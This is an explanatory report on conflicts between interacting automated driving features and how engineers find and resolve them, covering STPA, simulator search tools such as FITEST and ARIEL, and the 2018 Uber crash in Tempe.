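The car moves only when it receives both commands. If 1 stands for movement and 0 for none, the interaction contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

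The command to restart the engine would also cause the command to release the brakes. When the restarted engine begins to push the car, Auto Hold's software treats the push as a request from the driver and releases the brakes. Engineers could fix this by making the release depend on the accelerator pedal instead of the engine. But they could find the problem only by examining the two functions together, since Auto Hold's rule works well in a car whose engine never restarts by itself.

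Cruise control adds a different risk. According to Volvo's *Auto-hold braking with speed-controlling functions*, the car drives on automatically after a stop of less than about three seconds. After a longer stop, cruise control goes into standby and auto-hold takes over the braking. In a badly designed car, cruise control might release the brakes before auto-hold applied them, leaving the car briefly unbraked.

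Manufacturers write rules to prevent such problems. Mazda's *Stop Hold Control* describes a system that keeps the car stationary even if cruise control is cancelled during a stop, and applies the parking brake after ten minutes. According to one Mercedes-Benz manual, lifting a foot off the brake pedal restarts the engine only if the brake-hold function is inactive. These rules, like the priority table in Cisco's telephone switch, are possible because one company controls all the functions.

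Kopeikin's 2024 thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, develops a more general method for controllers that work as a team. The method looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The change from cruise control to Auto Hold is a transfer, and a moment without braking would be a gap. Kopeikin applied the method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating together and found causes of danger that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed.

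### Avoiding a complete list

Even three functions produce many cases. If each can give one of two commands or none, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of commands. If the context has five features with two possibilities each, such as whether the car is on a slope, there are 32 contexts and 27 × 32 = 864 cases.

Placke and colleagues designed their method to find potentially unsafe scenarios without listing or analysing every case. Thomas uses a train-door example to show one way to shorten such a list. The process model includes the train's motion and position, whether there is an emergency, whether someone is in the doorway, and how far the door is open. Leaving out unknown values, these combine in 48 ways, which Thomas covers in five rows. Opening the doors of a moving train is hazardous wherever the train is and however far the door is open, so a single row can mark both of those values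 "doesn't matter" and replace many others.

*A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) similarly reduced the combinations of conditions that affect a cruise control's commands from 72 to 12, and then to 6. *Tool-assisted hazard analysis and requirement generation based on STPA* describes a program that does part of this work. The program simplifies the results logically and turns them into precise requirements, and the paper includes a case study of cars with several features.

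The shortcut works only if the engineer correctly judges what can be left out. In the constructed example, a low battery sets the car moving, but an engineer analysing Auto Hold might reasonably ignore the battery because its charge has no obvious connection with keeping a stationary car in place. To find the link, the engineer has to trace what triggers the other functions' commands as well as what those commands do.

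Thomas's tables can also show situations in which every option is dangerous. In one example, a valve controls the flow of steam from a nuclear plant's steam generator. If a pipe bursts while the backup cooling is inadequate, leaving the valve open could spread contamination or cause other damage, but closing it would cut off the only working cooling system. A program can find this conflict by comparing the table for giving the command with the table for withholding it. People still have to choose the lesser danger, and Thomas suggests it may be best to leave the valve open until the operators find a solution.

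### Comparing STPA with brainstorming

*Missing no Interaction* (Abdulkhaleq, Baumeister et al., 2018) compares STPA with a safety expert's brainstorming. The researchers, from the University of Stuttgart and the car-parts company Continental, looked for dangers that can arise when Continental's automated highway-driving system, Cruising Chauffeur, changes lanes and everything works as specified. Their STPA identified 12 hazards and 14 unsafe control actions, and led to 41 safety requirements.

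The brainstorming produced six requirements about lane changes, but only three matched a requirement from STPA. One that STPA missed prohibits automatic lane changes while the system is handing control back to the driver. The team classified this danger as a "mode interaction" because two normal behaviours cause it together. Dangers of this kind matter when several functions share a car.

STPA also found things the expert had missed. Discussing one of its requirements led the team to a new rule against changing lanes when the system temporarily fails to detect the lane marking, since the marking might be a solid line. The comparison supports the claim that the two methods complement each other, but not Abdulkhaleq and colleagues' stronger conclusion that STPA can address all kinds of interactions. It covers only one driving function and six brainstormed requirements, too few to estimate reliably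 how much either method misses.

The difference may arise partly because the team applied STPA to two traffic situations, whereas the expert typically imagined a new situation for each requirement. STPA's requirements were also more abstract. One forbids lane changes that road and traffic conditions do not allow, while the matching requirement from the brainstorming forbids blocking a corridor that other drivers have opened for emergency vehicles. A programmer trying to follow the abstract rule could overlook emergency vehicles.

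### Coordinating through physics

After finding a conflict, engineers must still decide how to resolve it. *Investigating and Coordinating Safety-critical Feature Interactions in Automotive Systems Using Simulation* (2017) modelled car features alone and together. It found that giving one feature priority over another can be insufficient. Coordinating the features through a physical quantity involved in their interaction appeared to be necessary and sufficient.

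A ranking may not help with the car at the red light. Idle stop commands the engine and Auto Hold commands the brakes, so the car can carry out both commands and neither needs priority. A better rule would require enough brake force to keep the car's speed at zero until the driver asks to move, whatever the engine does.

The simulation result may not hold for every set of features. Its remedy also requires something that can measure the shared quantity and act on it. A car can measure its own speed, but for the walker in the heat the shared quantity is bodily strain, which the watch can only estimate and the assistant and navigation app do not measure.

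### Limits of the analysis

STPA can identify an unsafe combination, such as an engine restart and a brake release, but it does not estimate how often that combination will occur. It could not have supplied the figure of 30 heat illnesses per 10,000 trips in the walker's case.

*Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at the Chinese carmaker BYD, combines STPA with another method that rates how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how well the driver could control it. The ratings give a rough ranking that helps engineers decide which unsafe commands to investigate further, but they are not measured accident rates.

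Zhong and colleagues also report that the industry still does relatively little safety analysis of whole vehicles. They divide a car's functions into groups, with braking under motion control and the battery under energy management. This makes the analysis more manageable, but analysts also need to check the connections between groups. For example, a low battery that restarts the engine can cause a problem that involves both groups.

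Another limit is that analysts need to know when each controller will give its commands, and carmakers often buy functions from suppliers that keep some details confidential. Similar gaps arise with AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods to an AI coding agent that a leading AI company uses internally. The paper uses each method to identify hazardous scenarios until the public information runs out, then specifies what the company would have to disclose for the analysis to continue.

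An analyst could start the same way with the assistant, watch and navigation app. Their outputs are easy to list: a booking, a suggestion to exercise and a route. But even the assistant's maker may not be able to write a complete rule for when it will book a meeting.

*FASR*, a 2026 paper on a tool that automates the search for unsafe control actions, notes that people still do most steps of STPA by hand, which can be slow and error-prone. Engineers can also have a program search a simulator for conflicts.

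### Drivers and several functions at once

A driver needs a good process model too. Someone who uses Auto Hold, idle stop and cruise control has to know which function is active, what it will do next and what will switch it off. A driver who expects the car to stay still may have little time to reach the brake if it moves.

Thomas's introduction to STPA describes a serious example from aviation. On China Airlines flight 006, the autopilot was compensating for a malfunction in one engine. It reached the limit of what it could correct, and nothing notified the pilots. When they noticed the aircraft turning slightly, they switched off the autopilot to fly manually, and the aircraft immediately went into a nosedive. Thomas argues that such errors are symptoms of a system's design, so retraining or blaming the operator doesn't fix the cause.

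Even experts can misjudge how functions combine. Areen Alsaid, who studies how people interact with technology at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, thought that the lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control in her own car could not run at the same time. When she tried it, she found that they could, and the car controlled both its speed and its position in the lane as long as she kept her hands on the wheel. University of Michigan-Dearborn's *How can we make driver assist features play nice together?* (2025) reports this and describes a Toyota-funded project she was starting.

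The project concerns functions that control a car's forward motion or warn about it. They include adaptive cruise control, forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking, low-speed hands-free driving and one-pedal driving, in which one pedal both speeds up and slows down the car. If each of these five can be on or off, there are 32 combinations, though a particular car may not allow them all.

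In the first stage, ten people were to use several functions at once in real cars on real roads. Cameras would record their behaviour, and the researchers would question them during the drive and track their eye movements and heart rates. The team would then use the findings to design a simulator experiment that put dozens more drivers in challenging situations. The article described this plan before there were any results.

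Ten drivers are too few to show how often people misunderstand a combination of functions, but watching and questioning them could reveal what they misunderstand. Alsaid's team can then use the simulator to test situations too dangerous for a road, although people may react differently when they know they cannot get hurt. The team hopes to identify where the functions and their displays could be more intuitive. A carmaker could use such findings to redesign the dashboard, where a driver can see several functions at once.

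## Searching a simulator for conflicts between driving features

Engineers who use STPA have to think of a dangerous combination before they can prevent it. A program can instead try traffic situations one after another in a simulator, using each result to choose the next. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues built such a program (*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, 2018) and applied it to a system from IEE, a Luxembourg company that supplies sensing systems to carmakers. They used a simulator because sending a person or an animal across a real road in front of a test car is dangerous and expensive, and because engineers cannot repeat a full road test after every software change (Ben Abdessalem, *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, 2019).

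### Four features and one integration component

IEE's system, SafeDrive, partly automates driving with four features:

- Adaptive cruise control can steer as well as change speed.
- Traffic-sign recognition brakes, accelerates or steers to obey signs.
- Pedestrian protection brakes when the car might hit a pedestrian.
- Emergency braking does the same for other objects.

Pedestrian protection and emergency braking also accelerate the car back to its earlier speed once the road is clear, so all four features can command both the brake and the throttle. They send their commands to an *integration component*, which resolves conflicts and issues the final command at every time step.

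If cruise control signals the car to accelerate just as a pedestrian steps into the road, and pedestrian protection signals it to brake, engineers can settle the conflict in advance by giving pedestrian protection priority. In another, harder example from the paper, a traffic light is about to turn red and the car ahead speeds up to get through. Cruise control follows it, while traffic-sign recognition brakes. Braking is right only if the car can stop safely, which depends on its speed, the weather and the distance to the car behind.

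IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of rules for resolving the conflicts they knew about, which produced two versions of the system, SafeDrive1 and SafeDrive2. The study tested executable models of the features to find conflicts that the rules still handled badly. Carmakers commonly build such models before they write the final software, while changes are cheaper.

### What a test contains

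Each test is a list of numbers that describes how a scene begins. The list gives the positions and speeds of the SafeDrive car and the car ahead, the pedestrian's position, speed and direction, the position of one traffic sign, and one of ten levels of fog. The team included fog because, in this simulator, it affected SafeDrive's object detection more than rain or snow did. A commercial simulator called PreScan then runs the scene and records how everything moves, the commands from each feature, and the final command from the integration component.

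The system has five safety requirements, each belonging to one feature: avoid pedestrians, avoid other cars, stop at stop signs, obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance. For each requirement, the team defined a number that falls to zero when the car breaks it. For pedestrians, the number is the distance between the car and the person. For speed limits, it reaches zero when the car is at least 10 km/h over the limit.

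### Three guides to the search

The search program, FITEST, uses three measures to judge how close a test has come to exposing a conflict:

1. *Coverage distance* measures how close the test came to running a particular branch of the integration component, meaning one path through its rules.
2. *Unsafe overriding distance* measures how close the integration component came to replacing a feature's command with a less safe one, such as softer braking or stronger acceleration.
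3. *Failure distance* measures how close the car came to breaking a particular requirement.

The measures have different units, so FITEST converts each value x to x/(x + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. It then combines them in a fixed order for each pair of a branch and a requirement:

- If the branch has not run, the score is the coverage distance plus 2.
- If the branch has run without an unsafe override, the score is the overriding distance plus 1.
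- If the branch has run with an unsafe override, the score is the failure distance.

FITEST calculates the score at every time step and keeps the lowest. A score of zero means the car broke the requirement while the integration component was overriding the feature responsible for meeting it.

The two made-up tests below show why the overriding distance matters. In both, the integration component runs the branch that gives cruise control priority while a pedestrian is crossing.

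| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking that pedestrian protection requests | 60% | 80% |
| Braking that cruise control requests, and the car applies | 80% | 20% |
| Distance to the pedestrian | 1 m | 4 m |
| Score using coverage only | 0 | 0 |
| Score using coverage and failure | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score using all three measures | 1.17 | 0.80 |

A search guided by coverage alone rates the two tests equally, because both run the branch. A search guided by coverage and failure rates Test 1 higher, because the car comes closer to the pedestrian. But in Test 1 the car is already braking harder than pedestrian protection commanded. If a small change to the scene produces a collision, the car would probably also have hit the pedestrian with pedestrian protection acting alone. After finding that collision, the search would mark the goal for this branch as met and move on to other goals.

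Test 2 does better on the full FITEST score. The car is still 4 metres away, but it is braking far less than pedestrian protection commanded. If the pedestrian starts a little closer in the next test, the car may hit someone it would have avoided with pedestrian protection alone.

FITEST finds such changes with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with a varied set of random tests, one for each pair of a branch and a requirement. It mixes the numbers from promising tests, alters some of them at random and simulates the new tests. For every goal it has not yet reached, it keeps the test that came closest. The set therefore stays small, which matters because one simulation can take a few minutes. In a trial, an earlier algorithm that always kept 50 tests needed more than 24 hours for ten rounds.

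### What FITEST found

The team compared the full method with searches that used only some of the measures. Each search ran 20 times on each version of SafeDrive, for up to 12 hours per run, or 1,440 hours in all. The team counted a failure as an interaction failure only if the car broke a requirement with all four features present and the responsible feature passed the same test alone.

| Measures guiding the search | Average failures found, SafeDrive1 | Average failures found, SafeDrive2 |
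|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Coverage and failure | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Coverage, failure and unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches executed every branch of the integration component in every run. A company that stopped testing once it had covered all the code could have missed most of these failures. The searches differed little in the first two hours, and their results levelled off after about ten hours.

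The researchers showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures, each with one video of the whole system failing and another of the responsible feature passing alone. The engineers agreed that interactions had caused all four failures, said they had not known about them, and found ways to change the rules to prevent them. The paper's summary describes the detected failures in general as confirmed, but the engineers reviewed only those four.

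The comparison with a single feature shows that the combination matters, but not which of the other three features contributed. A failure might need two features or all four. FITEST can find either kind because it always runs the complete system. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues note that most earlier methods based on formal models looked only for conflicts between pairs of features.

Testing parts separately can also mislead engineers in the other direction, because a faulty part may do no harm in the complete system. *MoDitector* (2025) describes an experiment that introduced errors into the output of individual modules of a self-driving system. Errors that weren't extreme seldom made the whole system fail, and the failure rate for moderate errors was at most 17%.

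### Limits of the simulator

SafeDrive's simulated road had only one pedestrian, one car ahead and one sign, because IEE's experts wanted to keep the simulations manageable. No car followed behind, and none of the five requirements covered being hit from the rear. FITEST could therefore treat harder braking as safer, although harder braking is often not safer in traffic.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a pedestrian-warning system in PreScan and another commercial simulator. Searches in both found dangerous situations, but the same situation could have different outcomes because the simulators modelled sensors and movement differently. The only diagnosis consistent across both was that the system was likely to fail when the car drove faster than 72 km/h. Borg and colleagues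 recommend using more than one simulator.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a lane-keeping system failed on a road in two simulators but passed on the same road in a third. Results can also vary within a single simulator. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs with identical settings gave different results, partly because computing times varied.

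A failure in a simulator is a reason to investigate, which engineers can often do by replaying it elsewhere. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because some of FITEST's goals may be impossible to reach and nobody knows in advance which ones. Not every requirement can fail on every branch. The search deliberately looks for rare, dangerous situations, so the number of failures it finds doesn't measure how often they would happen on the road.

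### Repairing the rules automatically

After finding a conflict, engineers have to change the integration component without creating new problems. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) presents ARIEL, a program that does this. The researchers tested it on two versions of AutoDrive, a system with the same four features as SafeDrive. Each version had 204 rules, and the order of the rules mattered.

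In one failure, the car was following another car at more than 50 km/h when it reached a 50 km/h sign. One rule gave cruise control priority whenever the car ahead was faster. A later rule gave traffic-sign recognition priority when the car was speeding near a sign, but the system never checked that rule because the cruise-control rule applied first. ARIEL swapped the two rules and made the sign rule take effect farther from the sign, so the car had time to slow down.

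ARIEL starts with a set of tests, some of which the system fails. Each test runs the rules 1,200 times, so passing and failing tests use many of the same rules, and comparing them does little to identify which rule is wrong. ARIEL concentrates on the rules in force at the moment of failure and gives more weight to severe failures, such as a collision at high speed. It then changes a threshold, alters a comparison or reorders the rules, and runs all the tests again. If a change fixes part of the problem, ARIEL stores it and builds on it.

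One version of AutoDrive failed four of its nine tests, and the other failed two of seven. ARIEL repaired all the failures in each of 20 attempts, taking an average of 5 hours for one version and 11 for the other. The best alternative, a random search that could make several changes at once, repaired all the failures within a 16-hour limit in 12 of 20 attempts on the first version and 5 of 20 on the second.

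The researchers asked the system's engineers to fix the same failures, and the engineers almost always proposed adding a rule for the specific situation. After seeing ARIEL's repairs, they agreed that adjusting existing rules was better, since a long list is hard to maintain and each new rule can introduce another fault. They also said that nobody could work out such repairs by hand. But ARIEL never adds rules, so it cannot fix a failure caused by a missing one.

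Passing nine tests is also weak evidence about 204 rules. A reordering that fixes a speeding problem might cause a collision in traffic the tests do not include. Engineers would need to search the repaired system for conflicts again, which they could do with a tool such as FITEST.

ARIEL keeps AutoDrive's basic approach, in which one feature wins at each moment. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative for drones. When features conflict, the program relaxes the requirements so that each feature can still achieve part of its purpose. Someone whose assistant and watch give conflicting advice might prefer this kind of compromise, such as a later meeting and a shorter walk. However, every requirement must be written in formal logic, which would be difficult for a goal such as "keep my week manageable".

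### Several self-driving cars

Inside SafeDrive, one component issues the final command. Self-driving cars that meet on a road share no such component, so they are more like an assistant, a watch and a navigation app from different companies.

Most simulator tests of self-driving cars put one car among vehicles that follow a script or a simple model. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collision that such tests can miss. A self-driving car avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second self-driving car replaces the scripted vehicle, keeping its start and destination, the two cars collide because each changes its path in response to the other.

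Their program, EVITA, searches for such situations. It compares the path a car planned a moment ago with the path it plans now. If the plan has changed substantially and another car, a traffic light or a sign could explain the change, EVITA records an interaction and the direction of the change, such as further left or further back. The search favours scenes with many interactions, interactions unlike those in earlier scenes, and as few cars as possible, because a crash between two cars is easier to understand than one among eight.

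The team compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier program that also tests several self-driving cars together but searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. On a simulated city street with Baidu's Apollo driving software, EVITA found 53 collisions and DoppelTest found 30. EVITA's collisions fell into 14 types when sorted by point of impact, relative speed and angle, compared with 4 for DoppelTest. With a different driving program, EVITA found more types of collision on each of five highway and suburban roads.

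These results suggest that looking for varied interactions helps uncover varied accidents, but they don't show how many of the accidents required two self-driving cars. FITEST counts an interaction failure only if the responsible feature passes alone, but EVITA counts every collision, and some may be ordinary driving errors that a scripted vehicle would also have exposed. Cavaleri and colleagues acknowledge that a car's path may also change for reasons unrelated to the car nearby. All the cars in a scene ran copies of the same driving software, so the experiments did not test how different companies' cars behave together.

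In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a leading car company to assess recent testing methods, including one for finding deadlocks, in which several self-driving cars all wait for one another. The practitioners considered deadlocks less critical than collisions, but thought the method could become more relevant as more self-driving cars share the road.

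### Applying the method to separate products

FITEST only has to run a feature and read its commands, so a company could take part in a joint test without revealing its code. The other requirements are harder to meet for the assistant, watch and navigation app.

The companies could supply test versions of their products to run in a simulator, but the simulator would also have to represent the user. EyePhy's simulated body could cover some of the physical effects. The result also depends on whether the user follows the advice, stops to rest or ignores the watch, and a traffic simulator's models of cars and pedestrians are of little use for predicting that.

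An engineer could write a safety requirement that sets a maximum body temperature, which would give the search something to measure. But FITEST assigns every requirement to one feature and checks whether that feature meets it alone, and none of the walker's three products is responsible for preventing heat illness. A tester could instead require each product to stay within the limit alone and count a failure if the combination exceeds it, which would catch the walker's case.

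FITEST has to see the commands and determine which of two is safer. The three products' outputs all appear on the user's devices, so they meet the first requirement. For the second, FITEST can compare the force of two braking commands, but a walk has no such fixed scale, because it may be healthy on a cool morning and dangerous on a hot afternoon.

The three products have no integration component that engineers can read, so there is no list of branches for FITEST to cover and no rules for ARIEL to reorder. A tester could still search for situations that raise the simulated body's temperature, but that search would be guided only by failure. In SafeDrive, even a search guided by both coverage and failure found fewer than half as many interaction failures as the full method.

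EVITA's method needs no integration component, but it depends on systems reacting to one another. The navigation app may suggest the same steep street whether or not the watch has recommended a walk. If no product changes its plan because of another, the method would record no interaction, even while the products' combined demands overheat the user.

Even in cars, engineers may lose the visible commands that FITEST depends on. In an end-to-end driving system, a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate features that each issue a command. Song and colleagues consulted practitioners, who rated two questions about these systems as most pressing: how the change in design affects testing, and how to argue that the testing is complete. In their review, Song and colleagues selected 17 of 1,389 papers as relevant. Sixteen propose ways to generate difficult traffic situations,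 and only one addresses completeness.

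## The 2018 Tempe crash and the choice of which system controls the brakes

Engineers who find two systems in conflict can repair the rules between them before release, as ARIEL does, or switch one system off. Switching one off ends the conflict but also removes any protection that system gave. Uber switched off one of two conflicting systems in its self-driving test cars, and one of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018.

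Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a spot without a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

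### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the system predicts that she will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her |
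| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle directly in its path, can no longer steer around her, and starts a one-second pause in braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The pause ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of Herzberg moving steadily across the road. Uber also had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

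Uber deliberately included the pause in braking because it worried that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The system could brake no harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), and its braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If a situation needed more than this, the system treated it as an emergency and withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard again and the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator that the pause had begun.

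After the pause, the system braked if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It never braked hard just to make a collision less severe. Even without the pause, the limits would have allowed little braking, because braking that builds up by 5 m/s² each second takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained.

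### The emergency braking that was off

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a Volvo system that warns the driver of an imminent collision and then brakes. It worked when a person drove the car and shut off automatically when Uber's system drove. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the two reasons that Uber and Volvo reported:

- The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals.
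- Volvo had not designed the brake module to rank commands that arrived from both its own emergency braking and Uber's system.

The systems thus shared both the radio spectrum and the brakes. A resolution rule could have settled which braking command to follow, but it would not have prevented any interference between the radars.

Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the original impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

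The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function also had an upper limit of 43 mph, and the real car was going slightly faster than that when the system would have braked. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, partly resolves these doubts. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course at the same speed, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

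Neither result shows what would have happened if Uber had left City Safety on. Uber's radars, which a standard XC90 does not carry, might have interfered with the system and delayed the braking or triggered it for no reason.

### What the Board concluded

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

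The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and insufficient protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed these three contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

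The National Transportation Safety Board's statement of probable cause does not mention Volvo's City Safety system. In a separate finding, the board concluded that Uber removed a layer of safety redundancy and increased the risk of testing on public roads by deactivating the system without replacing its full capabilities.

Uber had removed another layer about five months earlier, when it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB notes that the effect of removing one layer depends on which others remain. Suppose three protections each miss one emergency in ten, independently of one another. Together they miss 1 emergency in 1,000. Removing one raises this to 10, and removing two raises it to 100. The interaction contrast for the two removals is 100 − 10 − 10 + 1 = 81 per 1,000, which is how much a company would underestimate their combined effect if it assessed each removal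 separately and added the results.

### Running both systems together

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with City Safety active while its own system drove. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a way to rank the two systems' emergency braking commands. The NTSB says only that the ranking depended on the circumstances. Both obstacles were therefore solvable, but solving them required the two companies to cooperate.

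Uber also changed its own system, removing the one-second pause, allowing hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and letting braking build up four times as fast. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber put a second person back in the car, added a camera that monitored the driver's attention, and limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

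When Uber replayed the crash data through a version of this software from September 2018, the system started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber's system might therefore have prevented the crash without Volvo's. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell from Uber's later driving how much City Safety contributed.

The crash shows that when engineers end a conflict between two systems by disabling one, they can lose a protection they turn out to need. It differs from the walker's case in two ways. Herzberg was not a user of either system, and Uber's system was not safe when it acted alone, so the crash is not an example of two individually aligned systems causing harm together.

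### A conflict in numbers

Several other rules would keep both systems running, and a made-up conflict makes them easier to compare. A car is travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph, and a person is standing in the road 42 metres ahead. The car has two systems that can brake:

- The emergency system has to stop the car at least 10 metres short of a person, so it requests 6.25 m/s².
- The driving system requests only 4 m/s², because a truck is close behind and might hit the car if it braked harder.

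A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v²/(2a) metres. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a person is 42 metres ahead. Braking at 6.25 m/s², it stops after 32 metres. If engineers have switched the emergency system off, it brakes at 4 m/s², needs 50 metres to stop, and is still moving at 8 m/s (18 mph) when it reaches the person.

With a fixed priority, like those in telephone switches, the same system controls the brakes whenever the two disagree. If the emergency system ranks first, the car stops 10 metres short of the person, and the truck driver has to cope with harder braking. The car also brakes hard at every false alarm, which worried Uber. If the driving system ranks first, the car hits the person at 8 m/s, just as it would with the emergency system off.

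Ranking a system second can still be better than switching it off, because its command takes effect when the first system sends none. This may seldom help in a self-driving car, where the main system is nearly always sending a command, even if only to hold the current speed.

### A separate rule for each variable

Fixed priorities have two drawbacks, according to Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*. Only the winner's command counts, and engineers must find a place in the ranking for every new feature. Their alternative gives each *controlled variable*, a quantity that the software can set, its own small program called a resolver. The resolver collects all the commands for its variable and combines them with a rule suited to that variable:

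| Variable | How the resolver combines commands |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | Lowest value |
| Steering angle | Average |
| Brake pressure | Highest value, or the average if the car is swaying |
| Warning chime | Most urgent sound |

A resolver can work without information about which features sent the commands or how many there are. It still ranks commands, but by broad category. For example, when setting brake pressure, it puts safety commands first, then the driver's, then those meant for convenience.

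Bocovich and Atlee applied the method to 24 car features. They needed only six resolvers, one for each variable set by more than one feature, although 24 features form 276 possible pairs. The study tested whether engineers could write suitable rules in the method's language, but not how a car would drive under them. Some of the rules could be dangerous. For example, if one feature steers left to avoid an obstacle and another steers right, a rule that averages the two may send the car straight into it.

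*Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee, 2017) describes a later simulation that did test driving. The car had 15 features and three resolvers, one each for speed, steering and warnings. The speed resolver follows emergency commands first and otherwise chooses the lowest acceleration.

In one run, cruise control aimed for 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 90. The car's speed kept fluctuating when the speed-limit feature could only request a target speed, but fluctuated less when the feature could set an upper bound instead. In a harder run, another car cut in at 80 km/h. The simulated car braked sharply, matched the other car's speed, and did not change lanes until its blind spot was clear.

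Zibaeenejad and colleagues excluded features such as antilock brakes and stability control from this scheme. These features need such precise control of the brakes that a general rule, written without knowing which features are involved, is unlikely to be good enough, so the brake control software has to coordinate them case by case. Two complete braking systems from different companies might also need case-by-case coordination.

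In the numerical conflict, a resolver that takes the highest braking request brakes at 6.25 m/s². One that takes the average brakes at about 5.1 m/s² and stops the car 3 metres short of the person. If the driving system fails to predict that the person will be in the way, as Uber's did for most of the last six seconds, and requests no braking, the average falls to about 3.1 m/s² and the car hits the person at 11.7 m/s (26 mph). Taking the highest request still stops the car in time, but then a false alarm from either system is enough to cause hard braking.

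### Relaxing both requirements

The drone software from Chu and colleagues uses the features' requirements as well as their commands. Engineers write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. Each requirement has a score, called robustness, that measures by how much it is met or broken. If a drone has to stay above 5 metres and its height at three successive moments is 6, 3 and 5.5 metres, its score is −2, because at its lowest it was 2 metres too low.

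For each requirement, engineers also set a minimum version that they would still accept. When two features conflict, the software proceeds in three steps:

1. It uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to predict the results of possible commands.
2. It searches for commands that satisfy relaxed versions of both requirements, with the smallest total relaxation.
3. If no commands satisfy even the minimum versions, it carries out one feature's original command.

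The team tested this on two simulated drones, each in 25 random situations. The first was delivering an organ for transplant, and a safety feature issued a landing command when its battery fell below 40%. The software could lower this threshold to 20% but could not relax the delivery deadline. The second drone had to stay more than 10 metres from a pursuing drone and more than 20 metres from the edge of its area. The software could reduce both distances to 2 metres.

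Averaged over both requirements, relaxation scored higher than a fixed priority for each drone, but a fixed priority did best on whichever requirement it favoured. In the worst cases, the second drone was already too close to the edge for any permitted relaxation to stop it from crossing. Its lowest score on the requirement not to cross the edge was −22.26 with relaxation and −46.26 with a fixed priority.

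Chu and colleagues expected relaxation to protect the minimum requirements more reliably than a fixed priority, but their results did not support this. They suggest that a fixed priority may be better for a critical function such as emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable. They tested only pairs of features, so it is still unclear how well the method handles three or more at once.

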